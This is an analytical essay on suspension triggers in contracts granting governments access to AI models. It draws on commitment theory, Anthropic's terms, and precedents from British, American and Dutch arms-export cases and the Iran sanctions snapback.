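# Suspension triggers for AI access sold to governments and institutions

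## What a suspension trigger is and what makes it credible

A suspension trigger is a condition, set in advance, that, if met, requires or allows a provider to pause, narrow or end a customer's access to an AI system. The provider is the company that offers the model or the cloud service it runs on. The customer is a government body or large institution, such as a defence ministry, police force or public hospital, that buys access directly or through a contractor. Most providers publish a usage policy, a list of permitted and forbidden uses that customers accept by contract. A suspension trigger attaches a consequence to a breach of that policy or to another event the parties have named.

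A provider's options for responding to a breach depend on where the model runs. In a provider-hosted deployment, the model runs on systems the provider operates, so the provider can watch for misuse and cut access. In a customer-hosted deployment, the model runs on systems the provider cannot reach, such as a closed government network, so the provider can enforce its restrictions only through the contract.

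An ordinary business that loses access to a model can complain, sue or switch to a competitor. A state can also use the law to compel supply, and it can retaliate by penalizing the provider outside the disputed contract, for example by blacklisting it. A provider that writes a trigger into a government contract therefore has to persuade the customer both that access will stop if the condition occurs and that it will continue if it does not.

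### Six parts

In a hypothetical case, an interior ministry buys access to a model to translate and summarise documents, and the contract forbids using the model to track individuals. A clause that can suspend the ministry's access must specify six things.

The condition is the event that the clause names as grounds for suspension. A provider can look in its logs for an act, such as "connecting the model to a database of phone locations", but it can only infer a purpose, such as "tracking individuals". The evidence is the proof that the clause requires. It may be logs, an audit or a court judgment, and the required strength may be anything from suspicion to near certainty. The finding is the formal decision that the evidence meets the condition, which the provider's own staff, its board or an outside panel might make.

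The action is what the provider then does, such as closing one user's account, blocking one kind of use, or cutting off the whole ministry. A graduated response fixes a sequence of such steps in advance, from notice through partial restriction to full withdrawal. The wind-down period is a fixed time in which service continues so that the customer can move to a replacement. A hospital badly needs this time, but a ministry using the model to hunt dissidents would use it to continue the hunt. The terms of restoration set out what the customer must show to regain access and who judges whether it has done so.

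Clauses also differ in whether they require the provider to act on a finding (a mandatory trigger) or only permit it to (a discretionary trigger). Even a mandatory trigger leaves room for judgment, because someone still has to make the finding, and a provider that wants to avoid a suspension can put that off indefinitely.

### The ordinary baseline

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* sets the default terms for customers that negotiate no special ones. It applies to everyone who submits inputs to Anthropic's products, including customers who reach its Claude models through cloud companies and resellers. Anthropic can act on suspicion under the enforcement clause, which states that "If we suspect that you may have violated our Usage Policy", the company "may warn you or throttle, limit, suspend, or terminate your access". An earlier version set a higher bar, with the words "If we learn that you have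 violated".

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the standard contract for business customers, contains the fuller mechanism. Its suspension clause covers all six parts, though some in little detail.

| Part | Anthropic's standard commercial terms |
|---|---|
| Condition | Use that breaks the law, the usage policy or the use restrictions; a risk to the service; a legal bar on supply; a material rise in the cost of supply; a vendor's withdrawal of something the service needs |
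| Evidence | For most conditions, that Anthropic "reasonably believes or determines" that they hold |
| Finding | Anthropic's own; the customer may dispute it, and either side may go to arbitration if 45 days of talks fail |
| Action | Suspension of "any portion or all" of the services |
| Wind-down | None for a suspension, only reasonable efforts to give written notice; 30 days' notice for most terminations by Anthropic |
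| Restoration | Reasonable efforts to resume access as soon as possible after the customer or Anthropic has cured the cause, if a cure exists |

The trigger is discretionary throughout, since Anthropic "may" suspend access but never has to. A customer that follows every rule can still lose access because a vendor has cut off Anthropic or because the service has become much more expensive to run, and Anthropic accepts no liability for the resulting losses. Anthropic can also end the contract for convenience or change its terms, including the usage policy, on 30 days' notice. These terms suit a company that has to police many accounts, some of which belong to fraudsters, better than they suit a ministry that plans to build the model into its daily work.

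The policy makes an exception for governments, letting Anthropic agree different use restrictions with some government bodies. These are fitted to each body's "public mission and legal authorities", and the restrictions and safeguards must be adequate "in Anthropic's judgment". In *Expanding access to Claude for government*, Anthropic said it had used the exception to let carefully selected agencies apply Claude to legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as work against human trafficking or the detection of covert influence and sabotage campaigns. The exception changes which uses count as violations. The policy remains a contract term for US government buyers who order through the reseller Carahsoft, because Anthropic's terms for them repeat the duty to comply with it.

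A clause like this costs the provider nothing to write and nothing to ignore.

### The commitment problem

Suppose the interior ministry connects the model to its phone-location database and the provider finds out. Cutting the ministry off would not undo the misuse, and it would lose the provider a large account and perhaps provoke retaliation. A provider that considers only future consequences will therefore prefer to send a stern letter. The ministry can predict this before it connects the database, so the clause does not deter it.

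Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which became the second chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), is the classic treatment of this difficulty. It focuses on threats that the threatener has no incentive to carry out, either before the event or after it. Such a threat works only if the threatener can arrange to have an incentive when the time comes. Schelling therefore argued, paradoxically, that the power to constrain an adversary "may depend on the power to bind oneself". A credible commitment, in this sense, is a promise that others expect the promiser to keep because breaking it would leave the promiser worse off than keeping it.

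Schelling's example is a man who would pay 20,000 dollars for a house but wants it for 16,000. Announcing that he will go no higher achieves little. But if he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit 5,000 if he pays more than 16,000, the seller can see that any higher price would cost him an extra 5,000, and must accept 16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling notes that the seller can get around this by offering the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, and threatening otherwise to sell at 16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing. This is harder to do if the buyer has made the bet with many people.

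If a provider fails to suspend a customer when an AI contract requires it, the penalty has to go to someone the customer cannot easily buy off, because a customer who was owed the money would waive the debt.

Schelling also gave advice on drafting, some of it from experience. He recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he saw the idea of commitment "evidenced continually in practice" during five years of work on the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for postwar Europe. In the essay he recommends leaving as little room as possible for discretion, because if the limits are vague, both sides will share an interest, when the moment arrives, in agreeing that nobody has crossed them. A threat should attach to overt acts rather than intentions, even if the acts are harmless in themselves, as when the law punishes carrying weapons rather than using them. The phone-location database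 is a condition of this kind.

The punishment must be visible too. In 1950 the agency that ran the Marshall Plan announced that it would raise or lower countries' aid according to the soundness of their policies. Schelling judged the plan implausible because the agency had not settled the base figures, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had changed anyone's aid. He thought small steps more believable. Ending a country's aid altogether hurts the donor so much that the recipient may not believe the threat, whereas a donor might really make a small cut for each small misuse of funds, and a few early cuts teach the lesson with little harm. A customer can also use small steps, committing violations that are each too minor to trigger a response if the only one available is large.

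Kydland and Prescott (1977) reached a similar result by a different route in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. They considered a government with good intentions and good information that chooses the best policy at each moment. In one of their examples, society would do best if nobody built houses on a flood plain, but once the houses stand, the best policy is to build dams to protect them. People know this, so they build, and the government ends up paying for the dams. If it could bind itself never to protect the flood plain, no one would live there and it would need no dams.

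In their two-period model, S measures how well things turn out, x₁ and x₂ are people's decisions in each period, and π₂ is the policy of the second period. The functions X₁ and X₂ describe how people's decisions respond to policy. A government that waits until the second period and then does its best will choose π₂ so that

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) = 0.

The best plan would add one more term to the left-hand side:

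(∂X₁/∂π₂) [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)].

The factor ∂X₁/∂π₂ is the effect of tomorrow's policy on what people do today because they anticipate it. By the second period, x₁ has already happened, so the government leaves the term out. Economists call this time inconsistency. In the ministry's case, x₁ is the decision to connect the database and π₂ is the suspension. The deterrent value of suspending comes entirely from the omitted term. AI developers' own promises to pause development face the same problem.

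According to *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy*, discretion appeared to dominate rules until 1977, since a policymaker with discretion could always adopt whatever policy a good rule would prescribe. Kydland and Prescott's result exposed a flaw in that argument, and they stressed that the problem does not come from policymakers who are "stupid or evil". They proposed simple rules, so that everyone can see a deviation, and institutions that make the rules slow to change except in emergencies. For example, they suggested that Congress legislate monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years. By that standard, a usage policy that the provider can rewrite on 30 days' notice does little to bind the provider.

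### How much does backing down cost?

A provider that wants to bind itself has two broad means, tying hands and sinking costs, which Fearon (1997) distinguishes for states in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*. Leaders tie their hands when they create a penalty that they will face only if they fail to follow through, chiefly the anger of a domestic public that watches them retreat. Political scientists call these penalties audience costs. Leaders sink costs when they spend money up front, for example by mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal.

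A provider would tie its hands by publishing the trigger and reporting every finding, and would sink costs by paying for a monitoring team. Paying for the team shows that the provider is serious, but the money is gone whether or not it suspends anyone, so the spending gives it no added reason to suspend a customer when the trigger is met.

Researchers disagree about whether audiences punish empty threats. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, examined international crises since 1945 and found hardly any sign that they do. They offer four reasons. Leaders avoid threats that clearly commit them, because they want to keep their options open. Publics care more about whether a policy is sensible than about whether it matches an earlier statement. Publics also care about national honour whether or not a leader has made an explicit threat. Finally, the authoritarian governments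 being threatened do not interpret the threatener's domestic politics in the way the theory assumes. In the Suez crisis of 1956, which involved the clearest ultimatum among their cases, the democratic side backed down and its public did not punish it. They found no case in which a public that opposed force turned on a leader merely for failing to use it as threatened.

The oldest answer from the theory's defenders is that sensible leaders make only the threats they expect to succeed, so the record contains few cases of leaders being punished for breaking one. Snyder and Borghard reply that leaders do sometimes fail to carry out threats, and that historians can observe what follows. Defenders can also cite surveys by Michael Tomz (2007), in which respondents disapproved of hypothetical leaders who broke a threat, and complained of inconsistency and lost credibility. Snyder and Borghard doubt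 that this carries over to real politics, because a survey may make the broken threat more prominent than news coverage would. They also cite experiments by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz (2009), in which audience costs shrank sharply when a president could point to new information.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg also published a sceptical study of audience cost theory. Slantchev (2012), in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, replied that Trachtenberg had ignored the theory's development since 1994 and that his reading of many cases was unpersuasive. Defenders can add that a public that grows more hawkish during a crisis will penalise leaders for retreating because it objects to the retreat itself, and in a formal model that penalty has the same effect as an audience cost. Even costless threats had some effect in a laboratory game reported in *Can Cheap Talk Deter?* (Tingley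 and Walter 2011). They deterred potential entrants in the early rounds, and defenders who had made them became more eager to fight.

A company has some advantages over a president in making a commitment credible. It deals with many customers at once, and Schelling thought that a party with many negotiations under way could stake its reputation more convincingly than a party with only one. But he added that this works only if both the commitment and the outcome are public, and government contracts are often secret. Anthropic's standard terms also treat a customer's inputs and outputs as confidential, which leaves the company little freedom to publish its evidence for a suspension.

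The finding that audiences judge substance ahead of consistency suggests that employees and other customers will probably object far more to a provider's part in an ugly use of its model than to its breach of a clause they have never read. A trigger is therefore more credible when its condition is something those people already abhor. For other triggers, it seems unwise to rely on reputation alone.

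### When the provider acts

The provider's choice comes down to a comparison. It will suspend only if

lost revenue + (chance of retaliation × cost of retaliation) < cost of backing down.

The figures in this example are invented and in millions of dollars. Suppose first that the contract provides only for a full cut-off. If the provider cuts off access, it loses 100 in revenue and faces a 50% chance of retaliation costing 1,000, for an expected loss of 100 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 600. Backing down would cost it only 50 in lost reputation, so it backs down.

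Now suppose the contract allows the provider to block only the forbidden use, and the provider must pay an agreed penalty of 20 if it fails to act on a finding. Lost revenue falls to 10. A ministry that keeps most of its service has less reason to retaliate, so suppose the chance of retaliation is 5%. Suspending costs the provider 10 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 60 and backing down costs it 50 + 20 = 70, so it suspends.

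The provider needs both changes. With the narrow cut-off but no penalty, suspending costs 60 and backing down costs 50, so it backs down. With the penalty but only a full cut-off available, suspending costs 600 and backing down costs 70, so it still backs down. Even with both changes, the margin is small. If the chance of retaliation rises from 5% to 7%, suspending costs 80 and the provider does nothing. And if Snyder and Borghard's doubts apply to companies, so that reputation is worth only 10, the agreed penalty has to exceed 50 before the provider will act. Retaliation is the largest part of the cost of suspending in every version, and it is the part the provider knows least about.

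### When the customer is deterred

The customer makes its own comparison, and it has reason to hold back from misuse if

chance of detection × chance of suspension once detected × loss from suspension > gain from misuse.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the ministry would gain 50 million from tracking people and lose 400 million if it lost access. The provider detects misuse 30% of the time and suspends access in half of the cases it detects. The expected loss is 0.3 × 0.5 × 400 = 60 million, which exceeds the gain, so the ministry holds back. If the provider suspends access in only 20% of detected cases, the expected loss falls to 24 million and the ministry goes ahead. The expected loss equals the gain when the provider suspends access in about 42% of detected cases.

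The chance of suspension in this sum is the ministry's estimate of how likely the provider is to decide, from its own comparison, to suspend. Anything that makes the provider more likely to act therefore makes the ministry more likely to comply. Detection matters just as much, and in a customer-hosted deployment the provider may see almost nothing. If it detects misuse only 10% of the time, the ministry's expected loss is 0.1 × 400 = 40 even if suspension always follows detection, and the ministry is better off cheating.

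The narrow cut-off made the provider willing to act because it is a small step, but for the same reason the customer loses less. If the ministry loses 40 instead of 400 when the one use is blocked, a 30% chance of detection followed by certain suspension produces an expected loss of 12, far short of 50. Schelling's small steps only partly ease this problem. A narrow response may be enough if each step of misuse brings a small gain and a prompt small loss, but a customer that can take the whole gain at once will take it unless a larger response can follow the narrow one.

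### Two ways to fail

The trigger may not fire when it should. The provider learns of the misuse, compares 600 with 50, and decides that the evidence is not yet sufficient. From outside, this looks much like a careful investigation. Under a discretionary clause, the provider has not broken a promise. The next customer to consider misuse will think suspension is less likely.

The customer may also fear that the trigger will fire when it should not, a fear the Pentagon voiced about a sudden shutdown by Anthropic. Even a government that has never misused the model can then refuse the clause, insist on hosting the model itself or buy from a less scrupulous provider. To reassure the customer, the provider needs to make a commitment in return. Schelling called such a commitment a promise, as distinct from a threat, and noted that the legal "right to be sued" is valuable because it gives a company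 the power to make one. A provider that accepts no liability for a mistaken suspension gives up that power.

False alarms also weaken deterrence. In the last example, a ministry that misused the model had a 15% chance of losing access (0.3 × 0.5). Suppose a ministry that keeps every rule still has a 5% chance of losing access through error, a vendor's withdrawal or a change of policy. Misuse then adds only ten percentage points to the risk, so its expected loss is 0.10 × 400 = 40, which is less than the gain of 50. The ministry now does better by misusing the model, even though the provider punishes misuse as often as before.

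## Arms exports and military aid: how governments apply their own triggers

Governments wrote suspension triggers for weapons long before AI companies wrote them for models. A state that licenses arms exports or gives military aid is in roughly the same position as the provider in an AI contract. Its customer is another state, often an ally, which can retaliate or buy elsewhere, and evidence of misuse is usually in places the supplier cannot inspect. Britain, the United States and the Netherlands have each had to decide, under public scrutiny, whether events met a trigger's condition.

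### The British test

British law forbids exporting military goods without a licence. The Secretary of State for Business and Trade (the trade secretary) grants, refuses, suspends and revokes licences. The foreign and defence ministries are the main advisers, according to the UK government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026). The trade secretary must publish guidance on the use of these powers and take it into account. The current guidance is the eight Strategic Export Licensing Criteria, which a minister announced in UK Parliament's *Trade Policy Update* (2021).

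Criterion 2(c) requires the government to refuse a licence "if it determines there is a clear risk" that someone might use the goods to commit, or help others commit, a serious breach of international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and prisoners in armed conflict. The risk has to be clear, but the misuse only has to be possible, and nobody has to prove that a British part has already contributed to a crime. Under the 2021 statement, the government will not refuse a licence because of a purely theoretical risk.

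Schelling advised attaching threats to overt acts, but Criterion 2(c) attaches its consequence to a forecast. No log or photograph can settle whether a risk is "clear", so the outcome depends almost entirely on who makes the finding. An earlier version, which 33 Bedford Row's *Exporting Arms and Criterion 2c* reproduces, obliged the government to refuse a licence "if there is a clear risk". The 2021 text made the government's role more explicit by adding the words "it determines". This may change little in practice, since somebody always had to judge the risk, but under the newer wording a government that has made no such determination has not breached the criterion.

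The criterion reads like a mandatory trigger, and it more or less is one for new applications, but not for licences that exporters already hold. In *Al-Haq v Secretary of State for Business and Trade* (Males and Steyn, 2025), its main judgment on British arms exports to Israel, the High Court held that the legislation gives the minister a power to suspend a licence, but not an absolute duty to do so whenever someone might use the goods in a serious crime. The 2021 statement also allowed for exceptions, because it applied the criteria "without prejudice" to any "specific measures" that ministers might announce to Parliament for specific cases.

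### From assessment to suspension

The war in Gaza began after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. Males and Steyn describe most of the steps that followed in London, and Chamberlain's preliminary ruling (2025) in *Al-Haq v Secretary of State for Business and Trade* covers the three early refusals to suspend.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 9 October 2023 | The Export Control Joint Unit, the cross-departmental team that runs licensing, starts to review every licence under which military or dual-use goods could go to Israel |
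| 18 December 2023, 8 April and 28 May 2024 | Ministers decide not to suspend or revoke licences |
| 11 June 2024 | The unit reports that there is currently no clear risk, in line with the foreign secretary's view that Israel is committed to complying with humanitarian law |
| 4 July 2024 | A general election brings in a new government |
| July 2024 | The official assessment changes: Israel is not committed to compliance |
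| 18 July 2024 | The defence secretary advises that Britain cannot stop F-35 fighter parts reaching Israel without disrupting the whole F-35 programme |
| 29 August 2024 | The foreign secretary, David Lammy, advises that the clear-risk threshold has been crossed |
| 30 August 2024 | Officials put options to the trade secretary, Jonathan Reynolds |
| 2 September 2024 | Reynolds suspends about 30 licences and exempts parts for the shared F-35 programme |

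The officials who assessed Israel's conduct drew on reports from aid groups, the UN, the press and British posts abroad, a log of military incidents kept by an independent organisation, and talks with the Israeli government. According to the UK government's *Summary of the IHL process, decision and the factors taken into account* (2024), they concluded that Israel could reasonably have done more to let aid into Gaza, that there were credible claims it had mistreated detainees, and that it was denying the Red Cross access to places of detention without a satisfactory reason. They reached no determinative judgment on the bombing and ground fighting, partly because that would have required information that Israel held, such as intended targets and expected civilian harm.

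The government therefore suspended exports of aircraft and targeting parts based largely on evidence about food and prisoners. It reasoned that a state's poor record in those two areas was cause for concern about how it fought as well. That inference is open to challenge, but without it the customer could have blocked the finding by withholding its targeting files. A provider whose model runs on a closed military network faces much the same difficulty. If the contract accepts only direct proof of misuse, the customer could prevent a suspension by withholding that proof.

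Lammy called his conclusion the only one available to him, and Males and Steyn recorded that it was not finely balanced. Officials had reached the opposite conclusion eleven weeks earlier. The evidence had grown in the meantime, but the government had also changed and a lawsuit was nearing a hearing. Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, had challenged the exports in December 2023, and Chamberlain's chronology places the suspension on the day before a hearing in its case. According to GDN Online's *Court rejects NGO’s challenge over F-35 parts to Israel*, Al-Haq says its claim contributed to the decision. All three changes fell within a few weeks of each other, so it is not possible to tell from their timing which mattered most.

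World Peace Foundation's *Missing in Action* (2024) had already argued that the British state uses export controls mainly to manage controversy once critics have raised it, and does little with them to prevent harm. The three refusals followed by a suspension on the eve of a hearing fit that account. The papers that the government disclosed fit it less well. They show officials working through the test in detail, the judges found that the officials had done so with care, and nobody in the case disputed the officials' good faith.

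Reynolds suspended only the licences for items that officials thought Israel would use in Gaza. His other main option was to suspend every licence for the Israeli military, which his officials described as sending "a political signal" because it would exceed what the criteria required. The UK government's *UK suspends around 30 arms export licences to Israel* puts the total at approximately 350 licences, so the suspension covered roughly one in twelve by number, though its share by value may differ. UK Parliament's *Statement from the Secretary of State for Business and Trade* (2024) lists parts for F-16 fighters and drones, naval systems and targeting equipment among the affected items.

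The suspension took effect immediately, with no wind-down period. Reynolds told Parliament that assessments would continue and might in time allow him to reinstate the licences, but he did not say what Israel would have to do. Israel's defence minister was "disheartened" by even this limited step, according to Reuters' *Israel's defence minister 'disheartened' over UK's decision to reduce arms export* (2024).

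### Parts that go into a shared pool

The F-35 is a stealth fighter that eight partner nations build and maintain together. Britain contributes more components than any partner except the United States, and is the only supplier of many that the aircraft cannot fly without, including ejection seats. Israel is a customer of the programme, buying finished aircraft and drawing replacement parts from a shared stock called the Global Spares Pool.

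Officials told ministers that Britain could stop parts going directly to Israel but generally could not tell who would end up with a part once it had entered the pool. Al-Haq proposed a "simple mechanism" in which Britain would tell the pool's operators not to send British parts to Israel. The defence ministry's witness, Keith Bethell, replied that the United States owns the spares and that the partners can change the arrangements only by consensus. Males and Steyn accepted this, as did the security-cleared lawyer who represented Al-Haq's interests in the closed part of the hearing.

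This left Reynolds with a choice between supplying the programme as before and withdrawing from it. The defence secretary had warned that even a brief interruption would have a "profound impact on international peace and security" and undermine American confidence in Britain and NATO. Reynolds exempted the F-35 parts unless officials could identify them as destined for Israel.

In pleadings that Chamberlain quotes, the government said Reynolds accepted "without caveat" a clear risk that Israel might commit serious violations, including with F-35s. It did not argue that F-35s were less likely to be used in violations than the aircraft whose parts it had stopped. The trigger's condition was met for these parts, but the minister declined to suspend them. Amnesty International UK called this a blank cheque for the fighter programme and described the whole suspension as "riddled with loopholes".

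A provider may be more willing to act, rather than back down, if it can cut off only the offender. In this case, nobody could make the cut-off that narrow. Exemptions are likely wherever one supply line serves both the offender and customers the supplier cannot do without. An AI provider would create the same problem if it sold access through a contractor that ran a dozen agencies on one account. Separate accounts for each agency would be easy to arrange when the parties sign the contract, but very hard to obtain during a dispute.

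### What a British court would review

After September 2024, Al-Haq focused its case on the F-35 exemption. Males and Steyn heard it in May 2025 and rejected every ground on 30 June. Much of Al-Haq's argument rested on treaties, including the Geneva Conventions, the Arms Trade Treaty and the Genocide Convention. English courts do not enforce a treaty unless Parliament has made it part of domestic law or a question of domestic law depends on it. Al-Haq argued that its case raised such a question because the export criteria commit the government to respecting Britain's international obligations.

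The judges answered that any such link could exist only if Reynolds had been applying the criteria, but he had used the policy's wording on "specific measures" to act outside the criteria. He still needed a good reason to depart from a published policy. Because his reason concerned national security, the judges gave his view great weight, and they held that he had rationally concluded he faced a "blunt choice" between the exemption and leaving the programme. They concluded that whether to withdraw was a political question for ministers, who answer to Parliament and the voters.

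The Court of Appeal refused Al-Haq permission to appeal on 12 November 2025. In *Al-Haq v SSBT*, Dingemans (2025) treated the finding that Reynolds had set the criteria aside as a finding of fact that an appeal could not overturn, and the other two judges agreed with him. Al-Haq had also complained that ministers carefully weighed the dangers of suspension but did not assess how grave the danger to Gaza's civilians was. Dingemans still thought the process rational, because ministers could take the view that the need to supply the pool would always outweigh any consideration against it. Al-Haq announced the end of the case in *Our Legal Challenge Against the UK's Licensing of Weapons to Israel Concludes* (2025).

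The result favours ministers who openly depart from the rule. Had Reynolds claimed that the F-35 parts passed the test, a court might at least have considered examining the claim. Because he admitted that they failed it and announced an exception, the court asked only whether his reason was rational. Announcing an exception does show Parliament, the public and other customers exactly where the commitment stops, which stretching the meaning of "clear risk" would have concealed. But if a government can lawfully set aside its own trigger by announcing an exception, the only restraint is the embarrassment of announcing it.

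### The American coup clause and Egypt

The United States has a trigger whose text contains no such exception, or at least contained none in 2013. Since the 1980s, Congress's annual foreign-aid legislation has barred direct assistance to the government of a country whose military has deposed its elected leader in a coup. Aid can resume once the Secretary of State certifies that a democratically elected government has taken office. The clause is mandatory, and the act that triggers it is easy to observe.

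On 3 July 2013, after mass protests against his rule, the Egyptian army removed President Mohamed Morsi, who had been elected the year before. Egypt was receiving about 1.3 billion dollars a year in American military aid, much of which paid for American-made weapons, and Washington valued Egypt's peace with Israel and its cooperation over the Suez Canal. Late that month a State Department spokeswoman said that the law did not require the department to formally determine whether a coup had taken place, and that doing so would not serve the national interest.

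The statute set no deadline for a finding and no consequence for failing to make one, so the ban never took effect. In October 2013 the Obama administration chose to withhold some large weapons, including F-16 fighters, and $260 million in cash aid, a small part of what the ban would have stopped. Congress passed special terms for Egypt in January 2014 that allowed aid despite the general ban, and Obama lifted the remaining holds on major weapons in March 2015.

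Defenders of the decision could say that a total cut would have given up American influence in Cairo when it was most useful, and that partial holds were more proportionate. That is an objection to the clause, which offered nothing between full aid and none. Because the clause left the executive no choice about the consequence, the whole political dispute shifted to the finding, where the executive still had a choice. The strict American text and the looser British one had similar results, with part of the supply stopped and the rest continuing, but the British government had to state its reasons.

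The United States has made a formal coup finding elsewhere. It did so about a day after Myanmar's coup in February 2021, when little American aid went directly to that government. It took more than two months after the July 2023 coup in Niger, where American forces ran a drone base. By then Congress had let the Secretary of State waive the aid ban for particular programmes in the interest of national security, which made an honest finding easier. Drafters can also address a failure to decide more directly by making inaction count as a decision, as the "snapback" clause did when it restored UN sanctions on Iran in 2025. An AI contract that copied the American coup clause would need, at the least, a named person who must decide, a date for the decision and a rule for what happens if the date passes.

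### Dutch judges and the same aircraft

A warehouse in the Netherlands supplies American-owned F-35 spare parts to European and other countries, including Israel. Oxfam Novib and two other Dutch organisations sued to stop the deliveries to Israel. A district court refused in December 2023, but on 12 February 2024 the Court of Appeal in The Hague ordered the state to stop, within seven days, all export and transit of F-35 parts with Israel as their final destination. The appeal court itself found a clear risk of serious violations, and held that once such a risk exists, the government may not weigh it against its diplomatic and economic interests.

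British judges declined to examine the matter on almost the same facts. Dutch licensing rules incorporate European criteria that courts can apply, whereas the British claimants needed to find a link in domestic law to a treaty that had not been incorporated. The British minister had also announced that he was setting the test aside, which the Dutch minister had not done.

The order was narrower in practice than it sounded. Males and Steyn, who considered it because Al-Haq cited it, noted that the Dutch government had changed its general licence to exclude Israel as a direct destination but still treated the United States as the end user of parts that went into aircraft there. Campaigners challenged that route, but a Dutch court ruled that the state need not restrict parts going to other countries, even if they might later reach Israel. Males and Steyn concluded that Dutch controls on indirect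 supply appeared to be no tighter than British ones. Parts could still reach Israel through the pool despite the court order, much as they could despite a ministerial suspension.

On 3 October 2025 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that the Court of Appeal had gone too far in deciding the clear-risk question itself, because that judgment belongs to the minister. But it ordered the minister to reassess the licence within six weeks and kept the ban on direct deliveries in place until then. In a separate case the following month, the Court of Appeal in The Hague declined to impose a wider ban on arms exports to Israel. According to GLAN's *Court of Appeal refuses challenge to F-35 exports*, a statement by lawyers who had supported Al-Haq, a Dutch court also concluded that there was a serious risk that Israel was committing genocide.

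The Dutch Supreme Court's solution suits suspension triggers well. A judge or an outside panel may lack the information or authority to decide whether a customer has crossed a line, and a provider will resist handing over that decision. A reviewer can much more easily require the provider to decide by a fixed date, with supply suspended until it does. In 2013 nobody could force the State Department to call the events in Cairo a coup or to explain why they were not one, but an order like the Dutch one would have required it to take a position.

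Emily Thornberry, who chairs the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee, said in September 2026 that the Dutch now send F-35 parts to America in boxes marked "not to be used in Israel", and that Britain should do the same. *UK almost triples its block on arms export licences to Israel* (Prinsley, 2026) reports her remark but does not confirm the practice. If she is right, the label would at least put a breach on record, but it could not prevent one, because the United States owns the spares and the operators of the pool would have to choose to honour the label.

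### Acting against one unit

The Leahy law, named after US senator Patrick Leahy, avoids the all-or-nothing problem by targeting individual units. Congress first passed it in 1997, and the State Department and the Pentagon now each have their own version. It bars assistance to any unit of a foreign security force when the department has credible information that the unit has committed a gross violation of human rights, such as torture, extrajudicial killing or enforced disappearance. The rest of the country's forces keep their aid. Microsoft made a similarly narrow cut in 2025, when it ended some services to a single Israeli military unit.

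The State Department's version allows aid to continue or resume if the Secretary of State reports to Congress that the government concerned is taking effective steps to bring those responsible to justice. This gives the government something specific to do, which Reynolds's statement on Israel did not.

A smaller penalty reduces the pressure on officials to avoid a finding, but does not remove it. In April 2024 the State Department said it had found five Israeli units responsible for gross violations, all before the Gaza war, and that four had taken adequate corrective steps. It cleared the fifth, a battalion called Netzah Yehuda, that August. None of the five lost aid. Former officials complained that Israeli cases went through a special procedure that was slower than the one for other countries and required approval at a higher level. The department could reply that the law is meant to produce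 such remedies. Outsiders can test that reply only if the department publishes what each unit did to be cleared.

### Did suspension change anyone's conduct?

The best available evidence on the British suspension is the government's own later decisions. Reynolds had said that better conduct could lead him to reinstate the licences, but two years later the restrictions had grown. On 8 September 2026 the government declared Israel's occupation of Palestinian territory unlawful and added a second condition for licences. By the end of that month, Prinsley reported, it had suspended or refused more than 80 licences or applications. That figure combines about 30 suspensions with more than 50 refusals of new applications, so it depends on how many applications exporters made as well as on policy. In UK Parliament's *Israel* (2026), a written answer of 15 October, the minister Stephen Doughty said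 a review had led to no further suspensions of existing licences, because the relevant ones had already stopped.

This suggests that Israel did not change enough to satisfy London. The suspension may still have had some effect, but nobody can observe what Israel would have done without it, and other governments were applying pressure at the time. Britain's leverage also seems to have been small. The government told the High Court that Israel did not depend on F-35s to continue the campaign, and Males and Steyn held that halting British F-35 parts would not remove the danger to life in Gaza.

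A customer with other patrons can wait out a partial suspension, as Egypt's rulers did after Morsi's removal. Within days of the removal, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait pledged Cairo 12 billion dollars, many times what Washington later withheld. When Obama released the withheld weapons in 2015, his administration cited national security and did not certify that Egypt had made progress towards democracy.

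These cases are also a biased sample, which weakens any conclusion drawn from them. A government that believes in a trigger and complies never appears in the record of suspensions, so the record includes only customers whom the threat failed to deter. The debate over whether publics punish leaders for empty threats has the same problem. Evidence of successful deterrence would have to come from a state that wanted to misuse its weapons and held back, and few states will admit to that.

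Criterion 2(c) is a less demanding test because it concerns what British goods might be used for. A suspension can end Britain's part in the recipient's conduct without changing that conduct. By that standard, suspending the 30 licences did some of what the criterion requires, and the largest omission was the F-35 parts.

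## Sanctions: the Iran snapback, ownership rules and the Nayara Energy cut-off

The American ban on aid after coups never took effect in Egypt because officials could avoid deciding whether a coup had taken place. The diplomats who negotiated the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme guarded against a similar danger by arranging for sanctions to return unless the UN Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Under the deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), Iran accepted limits on its programme in return for relief from sanctions. The other participants were Britain, France, Germany, the United States, Russia, China and the European Union. On 20 July 2015 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, provided for the end of the UN's sanctions and created a procedure, known as the snapback, for restoring them.

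### A veto in reverse

The procedure has four steps.

1. A state that participates in the deal notifies the Council of an issue that it believes amounts to "significant non-performance" of the deal's commitments.
2. Any Council member may table a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If nobody does so within ten days, the Council's president must.
3. The Council votes on the draft within thirty days of the notification.
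4. If the thirty days end and the Council has not adopted the draft, the old sanctions apply again.

A UN Security Council resolution needs at least nine of fifteen votes and no vote against from any of the five permanent members. Russia alone could therefore block new sanctions on Iran. In the snapback, however, the Council votes on whether to continue the sanctions relief. Russia can vote for that resolution but cannot make it pass, while any other permanent member can veto it. The Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran* explains that a permanent member can table a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted and then veto it. The drafters intended this, according to JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2025).

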